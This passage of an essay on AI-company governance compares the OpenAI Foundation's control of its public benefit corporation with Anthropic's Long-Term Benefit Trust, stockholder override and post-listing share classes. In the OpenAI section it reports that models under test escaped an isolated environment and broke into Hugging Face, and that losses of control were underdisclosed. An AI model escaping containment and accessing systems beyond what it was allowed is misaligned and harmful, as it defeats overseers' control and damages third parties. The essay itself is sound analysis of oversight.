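| Not For Private Gain, April 2025 | Nonprofit's board | Capped returns, then the nonprofit | Nonprofit's board, if the attorneys general did not stop it |
| Kelly | Holders of mission shares | Good returns for investors, no cap proposed | Not specified, but the shares are not for sale |
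| October 2025 settlement | Foundation's board, through Class N stock | Goes to stockholders; Foundation has 26% and a warrant | Foundation's board, after notice to the attorneys general |

### Whether the Foundation is in control

Eldar and Ørberg see the settlement as a move towards a company that earns money for a charity, while Fried and Reiter think control for the sake of the mission survived largely intact. The legal documents support Fried and Reiter's view on safety, because they let the nonprofit stop a product launch, which an ordinary charitable shareholder cannot do.

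The committee has also used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and he reported no pushback. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee.

Other evidence from the same trial fits Eldar and Ørberg's view better. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part that "ensures safety". By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help it oversee the PBC.

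OpenAI defends the arrangement by arguing that the PBC can now raise money with ordinary stock, and that the Foundation stands to gain more than anyone else from the PBC's long-term success. The Foundation has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and protect society against risks from AI. By September 2026 its stake was worth almost $200 billion, and it can spend some of that now, whereas profits above the old caps might never have arrived. These arguments support the Foundation's role as a funder, but they leave open whether it can restrain the company.

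Critics doubt that the Foundation can control the company, because the two boards have nearly the same members. A director who serves on both must put the mission first on the Foundation's board but balance it against investors' returns on the company's board. The settlement required that, within a year, a second director in addition to Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and described the industry, including OpenAI, as not on track to make that risk acceptable. Christiano added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

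The *OpenAI Report Card*, published for the settlement's first anniversary, counts two independent members out of 11 and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The report is hardly neutral, since it appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups that had pushed for the state's original investigation. Its most damaging evidence is that, about two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Owning shares in a company's suppliers is a way around the rule that its stewards have no financial stake in it.

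### The Hugging Face attack and the planned listing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The committee's power to halt releases did not apply, because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees model development, including such tests, but its members are part-time directors, and OpenAI has not revealed whether anyone told them about earlier escapes.

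California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

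Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a charitable owner. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. It is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter much more.

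OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. By June 2026 it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), and in September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract with the PBC will survive the listing. A listing does not cancel either of them, and the Foundation's board would have to approve any change that weakened its Class N rights. But any new shares will reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stock and therefore its ability to protect a director whom other stockholders want to remove.

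## Anthropic's purpose trust and the powers that can override it

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a purpose trust under Delaware law, elects most of its directors, and no charity controls the company. The LTBT owns a single share with no claim on profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

### How the Trust works

Anthropic's investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" as early as 2021, and the company turned this into the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by three lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains how it works. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must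 first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they regularly need their colleagues' approval to stay.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. It can also remove the directors it elects.

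Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

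Receiving notice of a plan doesn't give the trustees the power to veto it, so a trustee who dislikes a plan has to rely on the directors to stop it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, which fits the published terms only if the Trust does so through the directors.

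Because the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, the 2023 agreement gave the right to sue them to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. Neither represents the general public, although the Trust exists largely for the public's sake.

### Why the designers included an override

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* bases the case for the Trust on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain with a company over how it affects them. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities and thought that laws had not caught up.

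Public benefit corporation status only partly solves this problem, because stockholders still elect, remove and sue the directors. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, which it called a different kind of stockholder, so that most directors would answer to someone without a financial stake. Anthropic meant the Trust for extreme situations and did not expect it to intervene in ordinary business. For example, the Trust would make sure that the company's leaders check a model for catastrophic risks before rushing to be first to market.

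Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the Trust's powers under the 2023 terms. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers without the trustees' consent.

This last route is the stockholder override, which Anthropic calls a failsafe. The Trust's designers saw it as an experiment they might not get right the first time, and wanted to protect stockholders if the trustees misused their powers. They made the supermajority required for an override grow as the Trust gained seats, because by then Anthropic would know more about how the Trust worked in practice and its models would be more dangerous.

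But stockholders can use the override just as easily against trustees who are doing their job at investors' expense. How well the override protects the mission depends on how large the majority has to be and on who holds the votes, which changed with the 2026 listing.

### What the listing changed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, has the same terms.

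| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
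| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share lets the co-founders win any general stockholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes, so the founders, unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, keep the same voting power when the company issues new stock.

According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

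Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer would therefore need longer to take over the board. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust could keep electing a majority of the board after the founders are gone.

The founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock. Mowshowitz's summary omits the size of the employee majority required. The founders could probably win over half the staff for a popular cause, but if they needed nine tenths, a small group of safety researchers and their friends could block them.

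Accounts from before October 2026 are therefore partly out of date, including Fried and Reiter's description of the board seats and the supermajority rules. As late as 7 October, loops found no override in the charter. The Class T stock could be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

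Outside the override, the founders' majority has limits, because Delaware law generally requires a company's directors to approve a merger or charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. A sale of Anthropic would therefore normally need both the approval of the Trust's four directors and the founders' votes.

### How it compares with Patagonia's trust

The Patagonia Purpose Trust has the same legal form as the LTBT but much more power, because it holds all of Patagonia's votes, while the LTBT votes only on its own four directors. Patagonia also has no outside investors and sends its spare profits to a nonprofit, whereas Anthropic's profits belong to its Class A and Class N stockholders, with no cap.

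The LTBT partly meets the first principle of steward-ownership, that people without a financial stake should hold control, because its trustees have no stake and elect most of the board. But the founders hold the rest of the control, and each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Their combined shares make up about a tenth of the company. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic expected shortly before listing, each founder's holding was worth $17 billion to $19 billion. Stewards in the strict sense have no stake to sell, so the founders don't qualify, although Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

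Anthropic does not meet the second principle, that profits should serve the mission. It has put about 5% of its stock, worth around $60 billion at the expected price, into a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. These gifts still leave most of the profits with ordinary investors. The OpenAI Foundation's stake entitles it to a much larger fraction of OpenAI's profits.

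### A dispute over a new model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. The Trust's four directors want six more months of safety testing. The founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who both sit on the board, want to release the model now.

Management acts first, because it runs the company from day to day. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, found no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to leave such decisions to the board. The directors might therefore have to find out about the release in time and put it on the agenda themselves.

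If they do, the Trust's directors can order a delay, since Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's business. With all seven seats filled, they win by four votes to three. But one of them resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. The vote would then be three to three, the chief executive could break the tie under the charter in force at the time, and the model would be released.

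With a full board, the founders cannot reverse the delay on their own. If Dario Amodei ignores the order, the same four directors can dismiss him as chief executive. The founders' 50.1% of the general votes lets them re-elect their own three directors, but only the Trust can remove the other four. The founders could try to persuade the trustees to replace those four, or look for stockholders with the right to sue the trustees. But the trustees are supposed to balance profit against humanity's interests, and it would be hard to prove that they had done so wrongly.

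The Trust's directors should prevail against the founders alone, but if enough employees side with the founders, together they can overrule the Trust and allow the release.

The staff could take either side. Those who own shares could gain from an early release, while those who joined Anthropic because of its safety mission might support the delay. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees backed the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's founders could also threaten to leave and take people with them. If five of the seven gave up their places in the founders' company, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days. The Trust would then have more formal power, but the departures would have left the business much weaker.

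Even a successful override would take time and would be hard to keep secret at a listed company. The directors might get part of their six-month delay, and outsiders would learn that the people responsible for the mission thought the model was unsafe. That disclosure may matter more than the formal power to delay, particularly if regulators are paying attention.

### Is the Trust too weak or too strong?

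In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that the Trust is too weak. It pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The listing partly answers this criticism. Amazon and Google have stock without general voting rights, and public investors can't outvote the founders, so an investment fund that wanted faster releases could not buy enough Class A shares to force them through. However, the people who can now override the Trust work at the company it is supposed to oversee. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

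The independent Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements for independent committees. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominations and governance committee, in a seat that would normally go to an independent director.

Mowshowitz also argues that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research organisation. At the time of the prospectus, one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees in office were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

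One reply is that trustees don't assess models themselves, so they mainly need to be good at choosing directors. But they also need to recognise when directors give too little weight to a technical danger, which is harder if they have to take the company's word for what its models can do. If the trustees worry less about AI than the founders do, the Trust might even support a release that the founders wanted to delay.

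Fried and Reiter have the opposite concern. They group the trustees with the directors of Ben & Jerry's as "self-appointed mission guardians" and think investors need a way to remove them, which would make the override essential to the design.

Since the listing, outside investors have not had that protection themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. They have to hope that the founders and employees would step in for them. The founders have some reason to step in, because they would lose billions if the trustees wrecked the company, although the money they have promised to charity matters less to them personally. Investors also bought their shares after Anthropic had disclosed this, and could have asked for a lower price.

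Both criticisms depend on what the founders and staff would do. Investors would need their support to override the trustees if the trustees became reckless, but protecting the mission would require them to withhold that support if the trustees were right to insist on a costly delay. The structure works well only if the founders and staff can tell these situations apart when a lot of their own money is at stake.

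### What the Trust has done so far

The Trust's appointments are the clearest part of its record. In October 2026, its appointees on the board were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. All three are experienced executives, but none is known for work on AI safety.

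The Trust had a working majority on the board for only a short time before the listing. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave it four of the seven directors. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, loops presumes because of a conflict of interest. The trustees left his seat empty for more than four months, although the vacancy left their directors with only half of the board and gave the chief executive the deciding vote.

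Turnover among the trustees has also been high. By October 2026 Shah was the only one of the original five still in office, and Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who became a trustee later, was no longer on Lichtenberg's list either. New trustees may bring fresh judgment, but they know less about the company and have had less time to gain the confidence to oppose its founders.

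When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic described the Trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and management. That advice could be influential, but outsiders can't see it. There is no public evidence that the Trust shaped, approved or opposed Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to loosen its policy on pausing work on dangerous models. The Trust's directors were not yet a majority, so they could not have blocked the change without help from another director.

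Ørberg and Eldar use Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a test of the company's structure. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Anthropic did well by that standard, since it held its position when it stood to lose business. Its status as a public benefit corporation may have made the decision easier to defend to stockholders.

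But the dispute is weak evidence about the Trust. Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon's terms and defended the refusal publicly, and there is no public evidence that the trustees had any part in it. A company whose founders held the same views could have done the same without a trust. The Trust would be tested if management wanted to accept the terms and the Trust's directors had to stop it. Even then, the Trust could only control how Anthropic responded. It can keep investors from choosing most of the board, but it can't stop a government from cancelling contracts or discouraging other customers.
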